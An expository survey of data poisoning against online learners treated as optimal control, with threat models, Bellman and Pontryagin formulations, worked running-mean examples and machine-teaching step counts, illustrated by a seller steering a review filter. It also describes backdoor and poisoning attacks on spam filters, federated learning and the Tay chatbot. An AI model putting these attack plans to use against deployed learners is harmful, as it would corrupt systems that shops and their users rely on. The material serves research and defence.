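# Poisoning learners that train on data streams, treated as optimal control

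## What does it mean to poison a learner that trains on a stream?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from in order to change the model's later behavior. Most research on it concerns models that train once, on a fixed set of examples. But many working systems, such as spam filters, malware detectors and recommendation systems, keep training on new data, some of which comes from people with a stake in the result. *WAPP* (2026), a study of website firewalls that derive their rules from live traffic, treats the people who generate that traffic as part of the system's attack surface. *Online AutoML* (2026) still describes poisoning as sparsely studied for pipelines that choose and tune their own models on streaming data, despite substantial progress on fixed training sets.

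An online shop might use a classifier to hide fake customer reviews. The classifier scores each new review on a few signals, such as the age of the account and the wording. Customers then report the review as fake or mark it as helpful, and the classifier trains on these responses as labels. A kettle seller who pays for positive reviews wants the classifier to let them through. The seller cannot tamper with the shop's computers, but can open accounts, write reviews, and report reviews or mark them as helpful.

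### Learning one example at a time

The *learner* is the classifier together with the rule by which it updates, and the *stream* is the sequence of labelled reviews in their order of arrival. The standard update rule in this literature is *online gradient descent*, which goes back to Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. Write $x_t$ for the signals of the review that arrives at time $t$, $y_t$ for its label (+1 for fake, −1 for genuine) and $w_t$ for the classifier's current weights, one per signal. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the weights fit that one review. The learner then takes a single step:

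$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so the learner moves its weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step and often shrinks over time. Two common refinements are a regulariser, a term that pulls the weights towards zero at every step, and a projection, which returns the weights to a permitted region whenever a step would take them outside it. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) includes the projection in its basic rule.

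With the logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$, the step adds $\eta\,y\,x/(1+e^{y\,w^\top x})$ to the weights. Suppose the shop uses a single signal, "account less than a day old", with a weight of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. A new account posts a fake review. If customers report it, the weight rises to 1.13. If the seller's helpers mark it as genuine first, the weight falls to 0.63. The false label moves the weight almost three times as far as the true one because the step is longer the more the label contradicts the current prediction.

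A learner that trains on a fixed set looks for the weights that minimise the total loss over all examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. Given both of those labelled reviews, one true and one false, it settles on a weight of 0 whichever came first. The online learner ends at 0.76 if the true label arrives first and at 0.81 if the false one does. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that attacks on fixed training sets commonly rely on the finished model being at a minimum of the loss, which gives the attacker an equation linking the data to the model. The last model on a stream need not be at such a minimum. It results from a long series of updates, and changing one example alters every model after it.

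### What the attacker wants

*Batch poisoning* means altering a fixed training set once, before the learner trains on it. In *sequential poisoning*, the attacker alters examples one after another while the learner is updating on them. The attacker's possible aims are much the same in both cases.

The attacker may want to push the learner towards a *target model*, a particular setting of the weights. The kettle seller might want the weight on account age to be zero and the other weights unchanged, so that nobody notices a general decline in accuracy. A rival shop would instead want to lower overall accuracy until the filter is useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, classes this as an availability attack; *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls it indiscriminate poisoning.

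The attacker may also want wrong answers only on chosen inputs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business that feeds fake likes and shares to a social network so that its content reaches certain users, while the service works normally for everyone else. In a variant called a *backdoor*, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger. For example, the model might learn to pass any review containing a certain odd phrase, and the seller would then put that phrase into every paid review.

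These aims overlap. If the target model is the exact opposite of the correct classifier, for example, reaching it also destroys accuracy. The aims differ in how many models would satisfy the attacker. A seller with exact weights in mind would accept only one, while someone who only needs a few kettle reviews to slip through would accept a great many.

Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they list three documented cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after less than 24 hours of contact with users. Cinà and colleagues recount that it had learned offensive statements from those users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam filter. Others submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing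 platform so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify that family. In each case the attackers relied on a released model that was still updating. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that they computed their inputs from the update rule, as the attackers in the research literature do.

### The threat model

A *threat model* is the list of assumptions about an attacker under which a result holds. Papers on sequential poisoning make such different assumptions that readers can rarely compare their headline numbers without knowing each paper's threat model.

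**What the attacker knows.** An attacker may know the update rule, the current model, the past data or the future data. These are not independent. Online gradient descent has no randomness of its own, so an attacker who knows the rule, the starting weights and every example so far can calculate the current model without seeing it. In security research, a *white-box* attacker usually means one who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and a *black-box* attacker one who knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. White-box knowledge is a strong but coherent assumption for a fixed training set, because the data already exist. For a stream, it also includes future data, such as reviews that nobody has written yet.

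Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore treat the *clairvoyant attacker*, who acts in sequence but knows all future data, as a separate case. Wang and Chaudhuri assume their attacker has this knowledge, including the order of the examples. They justify the assumption by arguing that secrecy is a poor defence and that adversaries can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. That argument supports assuming that the attacker knows the update rule, but gives little reason to assume knowledge of future data, which the kettle seller cannot reverse-engineer. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, more carefully describe clairvoyance as implausible but useful as an upper bound on what any attacker could do.

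The attacker Zhang and colleagues study knows the update rule, the starting model and the data up to the present, may also have a sample of data from before the attack, and has to estimate the rest. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) assumes a more limited attacker, who sees the stream once and never has access to the trained model. Its target is a *continual learner*, which trains on a succession of tasks and is meant to retain what it learned from earlier ones.

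**What the attacker may change.** In the shop, the seller can control a review's features (its text, the account behind it), its label (the buttons), or both. If the system learns from rewards, as a recommender that counts clicks does, the attacker may instead tamper with the reward. Margiotta and colleagues restrict their attacker to labels, partly because optimizing a label takes far less computation than optimizing an input with thousands of dimensions. When moderators or antivirus software assign the labels, the attacker controls only the features and has to find an example that does damage even when labeled honestly.

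There are two ways to limit how much the attacker changes. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter at most $K$ examples, changing each to anything within a fixed range of permitted values. Without that range, a single very large example could move the weights anywhere. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every example but penalize the size of each change. The first limit suits a seller with a limited number of accounts, and the second suits one who could edit everything but fears being noticed. For continual learners, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) counts the number of poisoned tasks and caps the average squared size of the change within each. It also distinguishes changes that shift the data in a consistent direction from those that only add scatter.

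**When the attacker must commit.** A batch attacker commits once, before training starts. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues replaces each data point as it arrives and cannot revise the replacement after passing it to the learner. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) considers an attacker with even less freedom, who can only insert examples at positions fixed in advance. This could happen if a shop imports reviews from one compromised partner site every Monday. A clairvoyant attacker, who knows the future stream, can settle the entire plan at the start, which Margiotta and colleagues observe turns the sequential problem back into an offline one.

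**Which models the attacker cares about.** Let $f(w)$ measure how well the weights $w$ serve the attacker, for example the share of reviews they misclassify. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two objectives over a stream of length $T$:

$$\text{semi-online: } \max f(w_T) \qquad\qquad \text{fully-online: } \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

The *semi-online* attacker cares only about the final model. This fits a shop that trains its filter over the summer and then freezes it for the Christmas season. The *fully-online* attacker cares about every model along the way, which fits a filter that classifies reviews while it learns. Zhang and colleagues use an objective similar to the second, an infinite sum that gives later steps less weight. They add a penalty for changing the data to that sum, which makes the attack a control problem.

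The meanings of "semi-online" and "fully-online" shifted within a year. Here they refer only to the attacker's objective, but in the 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues they also describe the attacker's knowledge and timing. In that paper, a semi-online attacker knows the whole stream and may insert examples anywhere, whereas a fully-online attacker knows only the past and is confined to the preset positions.

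### What a stream adds

*Order matters.* The two-review example showed a small effect of order, and the learning rate can make it very large. If the rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, the hundredth review moves the weights about a hundredth as far as the first would have, other things being equal. Wang and Chaudhuri ran attacks on streams of 400 examples. When the attacker cared only about the final model and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, two of their three attack methods concentrated their changes at the end of the stream. When the rate fell fast, the same methods concentrated them at the beginning. When the attacker cared about every model along the stream, they mostly favoured the beginning too, although on some image data one of them spread its changes out. Those attackers knew the stream in advance, so the results show where an alteration does most harm, but the kettle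 seller would not be able to work this out.

*The attacker can react.* Someone who poisons a fixed set has to guess how training will turn out, but the seller can post five reviews, check whether a sixth gets through, and adjust. Zhang and colleagues think this adaptivity could make sequential poisoning more severe than batch poisoning. Whether it takes less effort or is harder to detect is a separate, empirical question. A clairvoyant attacker who knows the exact update rule gains nothing from watching, because they can calculate every future model in advance. Any realistic attacker lacks some of this knowledge, so feedback helps them.

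*The learner may forget the attack.* Clean reviews keep arriving and correcting the weights, and the regulariser shrinks whatever was there before. Wang and Chaudhuri used a constant learning rate of 0.005 and a regularisation strength of 0.4 for one of their image tasks, which removes at least 0.2 per cent of any displacement at each step. Over 400 steps, that alone shrinks the effect of tampering with the first example to less than half. Vassilev and colleagues report something similar in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. Most backdoors planted through those updates disappear unless the compromised participants keep taking part, although they last longer when the attacker hides them in parameters that the model rarely uses.

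The learner's forgetting hinders some attackers far more than others. A seller who only needs the filter to fail on the day the shop freezes it can wait and attack shortly before then. A seller who needs it to fail every day has to keep paying for reviews, unless the learning rate has fallen so far that honest customers' reviews can no longer undo the damage.

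## How does a poisoning attack become a control problem?

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system that changes over time. Someone heating a draughty room has to decide how much fuel to burn each hour, given how the room responds and how fast it cools. In *optimal control*, the aim is to choose the amounts that minimize a combined penalty for fuel use and cold. The kettle seller has much the same problem, because each paid review costs money and shifts the classifier's weights a little, while honest reviews pull them back.

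Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, worked out this correspondence term by term. Learning theory usually assumes that examples arrive independently from a single distribution. An attacker's examples tend to be subtle and to depend on one another in odd ways, as one would expect of control inputs. Zhu took this as a sign that adversarial machine learning needed a different mathematical foundation.

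### Translating the attack

An optimal control problem in discrete time has this form:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \; g_T(w_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(w_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{t+1} = f(w_t, u_t), \;\; u_t \in U_t$$

The table gives the meaning of each symbol when the learner updates on one example at a time, with the kettle seller's version alongside.

| Term | Symbol | In sequential poisoning | For the kettle seller |
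| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | $w_t$ | The learner's current parameters | The weights on the review signals |
| Control input | $u_t$ | The example the learner trains on | A review and its label |
| Constraint set | $U_t$ | The examples the attacker is able to supply | Whatever the shop's review form accepts |
| Dynamics | $f$ | The learner's update rule | One gradient step |
| Running cost | $g_t$ | The effort spent on example $t$ | Fees, and the risk of looking odd |
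| Terminal cost | $g_T$ | How far the final model falls short of the aim | Kettle reviews that the filter still blocks |
| Horizon | $T$ | The number of examples until the attack ends | Reviews until the shop freezes the filter |

The learner's loss $\ell$ affects the attacker's problem only through the update rule. The two costs define the attacker's goals and can be unrelated to the loss.

The running cost might measure the distance between each altered example and its counterpart in a clean reference sequence, or it might be 1 at every step, so that the attacker tries to finish soon. Zhu gives several options for the terminal cost. If the attacker needs an exact target model $w^*$, the terminal cost is infinite for any other model. If a nearby model is good enough, the terminal cost is the distance $\|w_T - w^*\|$. An attacker who cares about a particular future input $x^*$ can require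 the model to classify it with some margin $\epsilon$. With the shop's labels, where −1 means genuine, that condition is $w_T^\top x^* \le -\epsilon$. Each such condition rules out the models on one side of a flat boundary, and several together leave a many-sided region of acceptable models.

If the attacker knows $f$, control theory offers two general methods. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, recording the remaining cost from each state. Pontryagin's minimum principle gives conditions that the best path must satisfy. If the attacker doesn't fully know $f$, they can plan for the worst case, using robust control, or learn by probing the system, using reinforcement learning.

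Zhu fits several other attacks into the same template, including tampering with a learner's rewards. For an attack on a finished image classifier, the state is the image, the control input is the change to its pixels, and the dynamics add that change to the image. The classifier appears only in the terminal cost. The template also covers a defender who adds training examples to make a model more robust. Because it is so broad, fitting an attack into it reveals little about how dangerous that attack is. The template's practical value depends on whether methods from control theory can solve the resulting problems, and Zhu concedes that they don't automatically do so.

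### Batch poisoning has one time step

When the learner trains once on a fixed set, the attacker acts only once, so the horizon is $T = 1$. The control input $u_0$ is the entire training set, and the dynamics are the entire training procedure. Control theorists have paid little attention to one-step problems, so Zhu expects few ready-made algorithms for them.

The problem was already familiar in security research under another name. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote it as a *bilevel optimisation*, meaning an optimisation problem with a second one among its constraints:

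$$\min_{D} \; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_{\theta} O_L(D, \theta)$$

Here $D_0$ is the clean training set, $D$ is the poisoned one and $O_L$ is the learner's objective. The attacker's risk $R_A$ is the terminal cost, and the effort $E_A$ is the running cost. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that solves all of them. But if the learner's objective is convex and well behaved, and the attacker makes continuous changes, the inner problem reduces to a set of equations that hold at its minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). The attacker can differentiate through those equations to calculate how each change to the data would affect the trained model. The paper leaves label flipping, which is not a continuous change, for future work.

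In one experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". Setting that word's frequency to zero in every email achieved this with an effort of 390, measured as the weighted squared size of all changes. The optimised attack achieved the same result with an effort of 232.

Another of the paper's examples shows that the best attack depends heavily on the choice of effort function. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year between 1900 and 2000. That number fell by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide the warming trend. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack spreads small changes across the record. If it is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year. Putting the lake's figures into the paper's formulas gives changes of at most about 5 days in the first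 case, and one change of roughly 170 days in the second, which anyone who plotted the data would notice.

Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions for this method. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how attackers instead approximate the inner problem by running several steps of gradient descent and differentiating through them. This reintroduces the time steps, but the attacker must still choose one data set for all of them. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) has the same structure with a benign aim. Its state is the language model's parameters, its control input is the weight given to each training example, and an explicit constraint keeps those weights the same at every step. A sequential attacker doesn't have that constraint, so it can do at least as well as an attacker who commits to a single data set, provided both face the same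 learner, have the same knowledge, and measure cost the same way. In practice the two usually face different learners, so this comparison alone doesn't show which attack has the lower cost.

### The attacker's decision process

The problem as written above has no randomness, but the kettle seller can't foresee the next honest review. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. They write $\theta_t$ for the learner's parameters, $z_t$ for the clean example that arrives at time $t$, and $a_t$ for the altered example that the attacker passes on.

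The state is the pair $s_t = (\theta_t, z_t)$. It has to include the incoming example because the attacker sees that example before deciding how to change it. The learner then updates on the altered version, and the environment draws a new clean example from a fixed distribution $P$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim P$$

The update is deterministic, so the only uncertainty about the next state is which clean example will come. The attacker's action has no effect on that draw. This assumption is convenient but would probably be false in the shop, since the filter determines which reviews customers see and therefore which ones they report.

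At each step the attacker pays a running cost:

$$g(s_t, a_t) = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The perturbation cost $g_{\text{per}}$ measures the distance between the clean and altered examples. The nefarious cost $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the learner is from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Zhang and colleagues give three versions of the nefarious cost:

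- In a *targeted* attack it is $\|\theta - \theta^\dagger\|$, the distance to a target model $\theta^\dagger$.
- In an *aversion* attack it is $-\|\theta - \hat\theta\|$, so the attacker gains by driving the learner away from a good model $\hat\theta$, for instance one estimated from data collected before the attack.
- In a *backdoor* attack it is $\ell(\theta, z^\dagger)$, the learner's loss on a special example $z^\dagger$ that carries the answer the attacker wants.

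The aversion cost has no lower limit unless something confines the parameters, and their theoretical analysis assumes that something does.

An attack policy $\phi$ maps each state to an action. Its value at a state $s$ is the expected total cost from there on, with a cost $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The value satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

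$$V^\phi(s) = g(s, \phi(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\phi(s')\big]$$

The cost of being in a state is the cost of the current step plus the discounted expected cost of being in the next state, $s'$. An optimal policy chooses, in each state, the action that minimizes this sum.

The nefarious cost at time $t$, as written, depends on $\theta_t$, which is already fixed when the attacker chooses the action $a_t$. Changing the data therefore adds to the attacker's cost immediately but brings no benefit until the next step, so an attacker who minimized only the current step's cost would change nothing. Finding the optimal policy also requires an expectation over $P$, but the attacker doesn't know $P$ and has to estimate it from the stream.

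### A running mean, worked by hand

A learner with one parameter is simple enough to solve completely. The example below is an illustration made up for this purpose and comes from none of the papers. The learner keeps a running mean and moves it one per cent of the way towards each number that arrives:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(a_t - \theta_t), \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

This update is the one-cluster case of a clustering learner that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) introduce their own framework in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, with the same update plus a regulariser. Suppose the clean numbers are all 0, the mean starts at 0, and the attacker wants it to be 1.

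If the attacker supplies the same number $a$ every time, the mean after $t$ steps is $a(1 - 0.99^t)$. A constant push of 2 reaches the target after 69 steps, and a push of 1.25 after 161. The stronger push alters fewer examples and has a smaller total change (138 against 201), but the weaker push has a smaller total squared change (252 against 276) and a smaller maximum change. Even in this example, the better attack depends on the quantity the attacker wants to minimize.

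Now suppose the attacker cares about the model only at the end, wants to minimise the total squared change to the data, and has plenty of time. A number supplied $j$ steps before the end contributes only $0.01 \times 0.99^j$ of its size to the final mean, so early changes have little effect. The best plan starts with changes close to zero, increases them by about 1 per cent a step and ends with a change of 1.99. Its total squared change is 199, less than any constant change would require.

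An attacker who cares about every step has to keep paying after the mean arrives, because clean zeros would drag it back. Holding the mean still at $\theta$ requires $a = \theta$ at every step, at a cost per step of

$$\lambda(\theta - 1)^2 + \theta^2$$

This is smallest at $\theta = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. An attacker with $\lambda = 1$ moves the mean halfway to the target, and one with $\lambda = 9$ moves it nine-tenths of the way. No finite $\lambda$ moves it all the way. Varying the push doesn't help, because over a long run the average push must equal the average position, and the squared penalties grow with variation in either. For attacks on the labels of a linear model that learns from very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues obtain $1/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the weight on the penalty for changing labels. The two results are the same when $C = 1/\lambda$.

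Discounting makes the attacker less ambitious. Take $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values Zhang and colleagues used with their clustering learner. Minimising the long-run average cost would put the mean at 0.91, but with discounting it settles at 0.83. The attacker pays for each push immediately, while the benefit arrives gradually and counts for less. Solving the Bellman equation for this case gives a policy in the form of a straight line:

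$$a_t = 2.47 - 1.96\,\theta_t$$

The attacker adds 2.47 to the first number and adds less as the mean rises. The mean gets halfway to the value where it settles in about 23 steps, compared with 69 if the attacker adds a constant 0.83. If the clean numbers vary randomly around 0, the best change to each one becomes $2.47 - 1.96\,\theta_t - 0.02\,z_t$. The policy then depends on both parts of the state, the mean $\theta_t$ and the incoming example $z_t$, though the example has little effect.

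### Where the formulation falls short

The running mean has a simple solution because its update is linear and its costs are quadratic. The first limitation Zhu names is that real learners' dynamics are usually highly nonlinear. In the shop's classifier, the length of each step depends on how far the current prediction is from the label, so the optimal policy is not linear. The attacker may also know only part of the update rule. Reinforcement learning can compensate for this if the attacker can probe the system, but each probe uses up one of the kettle seller's reviews and gives the shop another chance to notice the attack.

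The template also assumes that the costs of separate steps add up, a limitation that Zhu raises in connection with attacks on finished models. The risk of detection often isn't a sum over steps. A shop might ignore fifty odd reviews spread over a month but investigate five posted within an hour. An attacker who knows what the shop counts can represent this by adding a count of recent odd reviews to the state, but the larger state makes the problem harder to solve.

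The most serious omission from this formulation is probably the defender. The learner applies the same rule whatever happens, while a real shop that sees its filter deteriorate will change something. Zhu acknowledged that research on such attacks was mostly not game-theoretic, and later work has begun to fill that gap. In the model of Bose and colleagues, each example is malicious with a fixed probability, and the attacker can choose it after watching everything the learner has done so far. The defender still can't adapt during the attack, because it sets quantities such as the learning rate and the strength of regularisation once, before the stream begins. It chooses them to minimise ordinary loss plus a weighted upper bound on the damage that any such attacker could do. Bose and colleagues can compute that bound for running means and linear classifiers, and leave deep networks to future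 work.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies federated learning with a defender that keeps acting during training. The state is the shared model. In every round, the attackers send malicious updates and the defender chooses how to combine all the updates received. Since the defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect, it first practises against simulated attackers, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, and then adjusts its policy during the real training. For continual learners, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* treats the conflict as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the learner's loss.

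The control view also suggests a defence, which is to limit how far an attacker can steer the learner. If the learner left every number outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5 out of its running mean, the mean could never reach 1, however much effort the attacker put in. The learner would also lose any honest data outside that range. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does a related calculation for models trained by gradient descent. It computes an interval containing every parameter value that an attacker of a given strength could produce, and uses this interval to calculate a limit on the attacker's success. The interval may also contain values that no attack can reach, so the attacker may be able to achieve less than the limit allows.

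## How few examples does it take to steer a learner to a chosen model?

Suppose the kettle seller could write every review that the filter trains on. The seller would still need a good many reviews to reach the target model. A more realistic attack, which mixes honest and altered reviews, needs at least as many in total if it faces the same limits on each review, because the seller could have written the same mixture alone. The number of altered reviews can be smaller than this minimum, because honest ones may happen to help.

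*Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose training data that lead a learner to a target model. In sequential machine teaching, the teacher supplies one example at a time and tries to reach the target model in as few steps as possible. Control theorists call this a *minimum-time* problem.

The teacher may be friendly or hostile. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) consider both someone who wants to train a small model quickly to imitate a large one and an attacker who generates fake clicks and watches how a recommendation system responds. In *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, Zhang (2021) treats an attacker who can supply any legitimate data as mathematically equivalent to a teacher, except that the target differs.

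### The greedy teacher

Liu and colleagues proposed a teacher who looks one step ahead. Write $g$ for the gradient that an example produces at the current weights $w_t$, and $w^*$ for the target. After one gradient step the squared distance to the target is

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\,(w_t-w^*)^\top g$$

The teacher picks the example that minimizes the last two terms. Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$ the difficulty of an example, because examples that the model gets badly wrong have large gradients. They call $(w_t-w^*)^\top g$ its usefulness. Gradients tend to be large early in training, so the teacher starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones later.

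If the teacher can invent examples, it can choose an input along the line from the target to the current model. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. For the squared, logistic and hinge losses, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the target grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

That is fast, but Liu and colleagues say that their teachers are not necessarily optimal and that checking every sequence is infeasible. A teacher that picks one of 100 examples at each of ten steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences.

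### Three ways to find the shortest sequence

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest sequence with tools from control theory. Their learner fits a linear model by gradient descent on the squared error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(w_t^\top x_t - y_t)\,x_t, \qquad \|x_t\| \le R_x, \quad |y_t| \le R_y$$

The label $y_t$ can now be any number within its bound. If it were unbounded, a single example with a label of about −141 would move the model from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, given $\eta = 0.01$ and inputs of length 1.

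In most of their theory, Lessard and colleagues let the learning rate $\eta$ shrink towards zero, so that the model moves smoothly and one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps. The model's velocity is then $\dot w = (y - w^\top x)\,x$.

One route is dynamic programming. Let $V(w)$ be the least time needed to reach the target from $w$. It satisfies the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*,

$$\min_{x,y}\; \nabla V(w)^\top \dot w + 1 = 0, \qquad V(w^*) = 0$$

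which means that under the best choice of example, the remaining time falls by one second per second. A solution gives the best example for every possible model, so the teacher could recover from any disturbance. But the equation has to hold at every $w$ at once, and it is usually intractable. $V$ may also have kinks where its gradient doesn't exist.

*Pontryagin's maximum principle* concerns only the best path. It adds a second vector $p(t)$, the *co-state*, which changes over time along with the model. Where $V$ is smooth, $p$ equals $\nabla V$, so it measures how a small change to the model would affect the time needed to reach the target. The principle consists of equations for how $w$ and $p$ change and a rule for using both to choose the best example at each moment. In the numerical method called *shooting*, one guesses the initial co-state, runs the equations forward, and corrects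 the guess according to where the model ends up.

The principle is only a necessary condition for optimality. The proof in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) assumes that the control is optimal and derives what must then be true, much as one derives the conditions at a local minimum. A path can therefore satisfy the principle and still take longer than necessary. Lessard and colleagues found two paths from $(-2,1)$ to $(1,0)$ that satisfy every condition, and Zhang gives their durations as 2.58 and 3.26.

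The third method, direct *nonlinear programming*, doesn't use the theory. For a fixed number of steps $T$, a numerical solver searches for any sequence of permitted examples that lands on the target. We then lower $T$ if the solver finds one and raise it if it doesn't. This search works because an input of all zeros leaves the model unchanged, so a target the teacher can reach in $T$ steps is also reachable in $T+1$. But the problem isn't convex, so the solver may fail to find a sequence even when one exists.

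### What the best examples look like

For the squared-error learner, Pontryagin's conditions are short enough to write out. The path must start at $w_0$ and end at $w^*$, and at every moment

$$\dot w = (y - w^\top x)\,x, \qquad \dot p = (p^\top x)\,x$$

$$(x,y) \;\text{minimises}\; (y - w^\top x)(p^\top x) \;\text{within the bounds}, \qquad (y - w^\top x)(p^\top x) = -1$$

The quantity being minimised is $p^\top \dot w$, the rate at which the remaining time changes.

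For a fixed input, that quantity is a straight-line function of the label, so its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range, $R_y$ or $-R_y$. Reversing the signs of both the input and the label leaves the update unchanged, so the teacher can use $R_y$ every time. Lessard and colleagues show that this also holds for the original learner with its separate steps, because any permitted example can be replaced by one with the label $R_y$ and a rescaled input that produces the same update. For example, if the weights are zero and $R_y = 1$, an input of length 1 labelled 0.25 produces the same update as an input of length 0.25 labelled 1.

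What remains is the choice of input, which depends on how the model and the co-state lie relative to each other. Lessard and colleagues distinguish five regimes. With both bounds equal to 1 they are:

| Regime | Model $w$ and co-state $p$ | Best input | Movement of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | $w$ is at the origin | Full length, opposite to $p$ | Leaves the origin in a straight line |
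| II | Same direction | Full length, pointing towards the origin | Straight to the origin, then regime I |
| III | Opposite directions, $\lVert w\rVert \le \tfrac12$ | Full length, pointing away from the origin | Straight outwards, then regime IV |
| IV | Opposite directions, $\lVert w\rVert > \tfrac12$ | Any permitted input with $w^\top x = \tfrac12$ | $\lVert w\rVert^2$ grows by ½ per unit of time until the end |
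| V | Not on one line | Full length, in the plane of $w$ and $p$ | A curve that stays in regime V throughout |

So the model either passes through regimes II to IV in order, sometimes starting partway through that sequence, or stays in regime V throughout.

The last row of the table leads to the paper's most useful theorem: some optimal path always lies in a plane, however many weights the model has. The input can be split into a part within the plane of $w$ and $p$ and a part at right angles to it. The second part doesn't affect $w^\top x$ or $p^\top x$, and the quantity to be minimised depends on the input only through these two products. In regime V a longer in-plane part always helps, so the teacher would waste any length it put outside the plane. Both $\dot w$ and $\dot p$ are multiples of $x$, so they stay in the plane if $x$ does.

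In regimes I to III, the model moves in a straight line. Regime IV is harder because the best input isn't unique, and some choices take the model out of the plane. But the model's length grows at the same rate whichever input the teacher picks, so the arrival time is the same. Lessard and colleagues construct a path that stays in the plane, where the model turns as sharply as possible until it points in the target's direction, then moves straight outward.

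When $w_0$ and $w^*$ point in different directions, the plane is the one that contains both. A teacher teaching a filter with 10,000 signals therefore needs at most two numbers per example to describe the best input, and in regime V it needs only one angle.

### The step counts

Lessard and colleagues compared the optimised sequences with the greedy teacher and with a rule that moves the model straight towards the target as far as the bounds allow. The learning rate was 0.01, both bounds were 1, and the target was $(1,0)$. The example counts for the straight-line rule come from Zhang's version of the experiment.

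| Starting model | Optimised | Straight line | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(0,\,1)$ | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| $(0,\,2.5)$ | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| $(-1.5,\,0.5)$ | 259 | 305 | 310 |

At each step, the greedy teacher chooses the example that brings the model closest to the target. It still needed 20 to 58 per cent more examples, and it did worse than the straight line every time.

The gaps can be much larger in a second set of tasks, where the two endpoints lie at right angles and one is twice as far from the origin as the other. With the nearer endpoint at distance 1, the optimised sequence took 148 steps and the greedy one took 233. At distance 8, the optimised sequence took 346 steps, the straight line 2,849 and the greedy sequence 10,581. The ratio of greedy to optimised steps roughly triples each time the distance doubles, which looks more like a power of the distance than the exponential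 growth Lessard and colleagues describe.

They also list the nearer point as the start, which can't be right. With these bounds, the squared length of the weights can grow by only about 0.005 per step, so going from length 1 to length 2 would take nearly 600 steps. The reported counts fit the opposite direction, from the far point to the nearer one. In that direction, the straight-line rule's formula matches all four of its counts to within one per cent.

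Computing the shortest sequence step by step takes much longer when the learning rate is small. For the third starting point in the table above, the solver took 0.012 seconds to find a sequence of six examples at a learning rate of 0.4, and 310 seconds to find one of 2,570 examples at 0.001. Solving the smooth version of the problem took about two seconds whatever the learning rate. It gave a duration of 2.59, which divided by a learning rate of 0.001 predicts 2,590 steps. The smooth solution gives a good estimate of the number of examples, but Lessard and colleagues point out that converting it back into separate examples isn't trivial.

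### Why the best path looks roundabout

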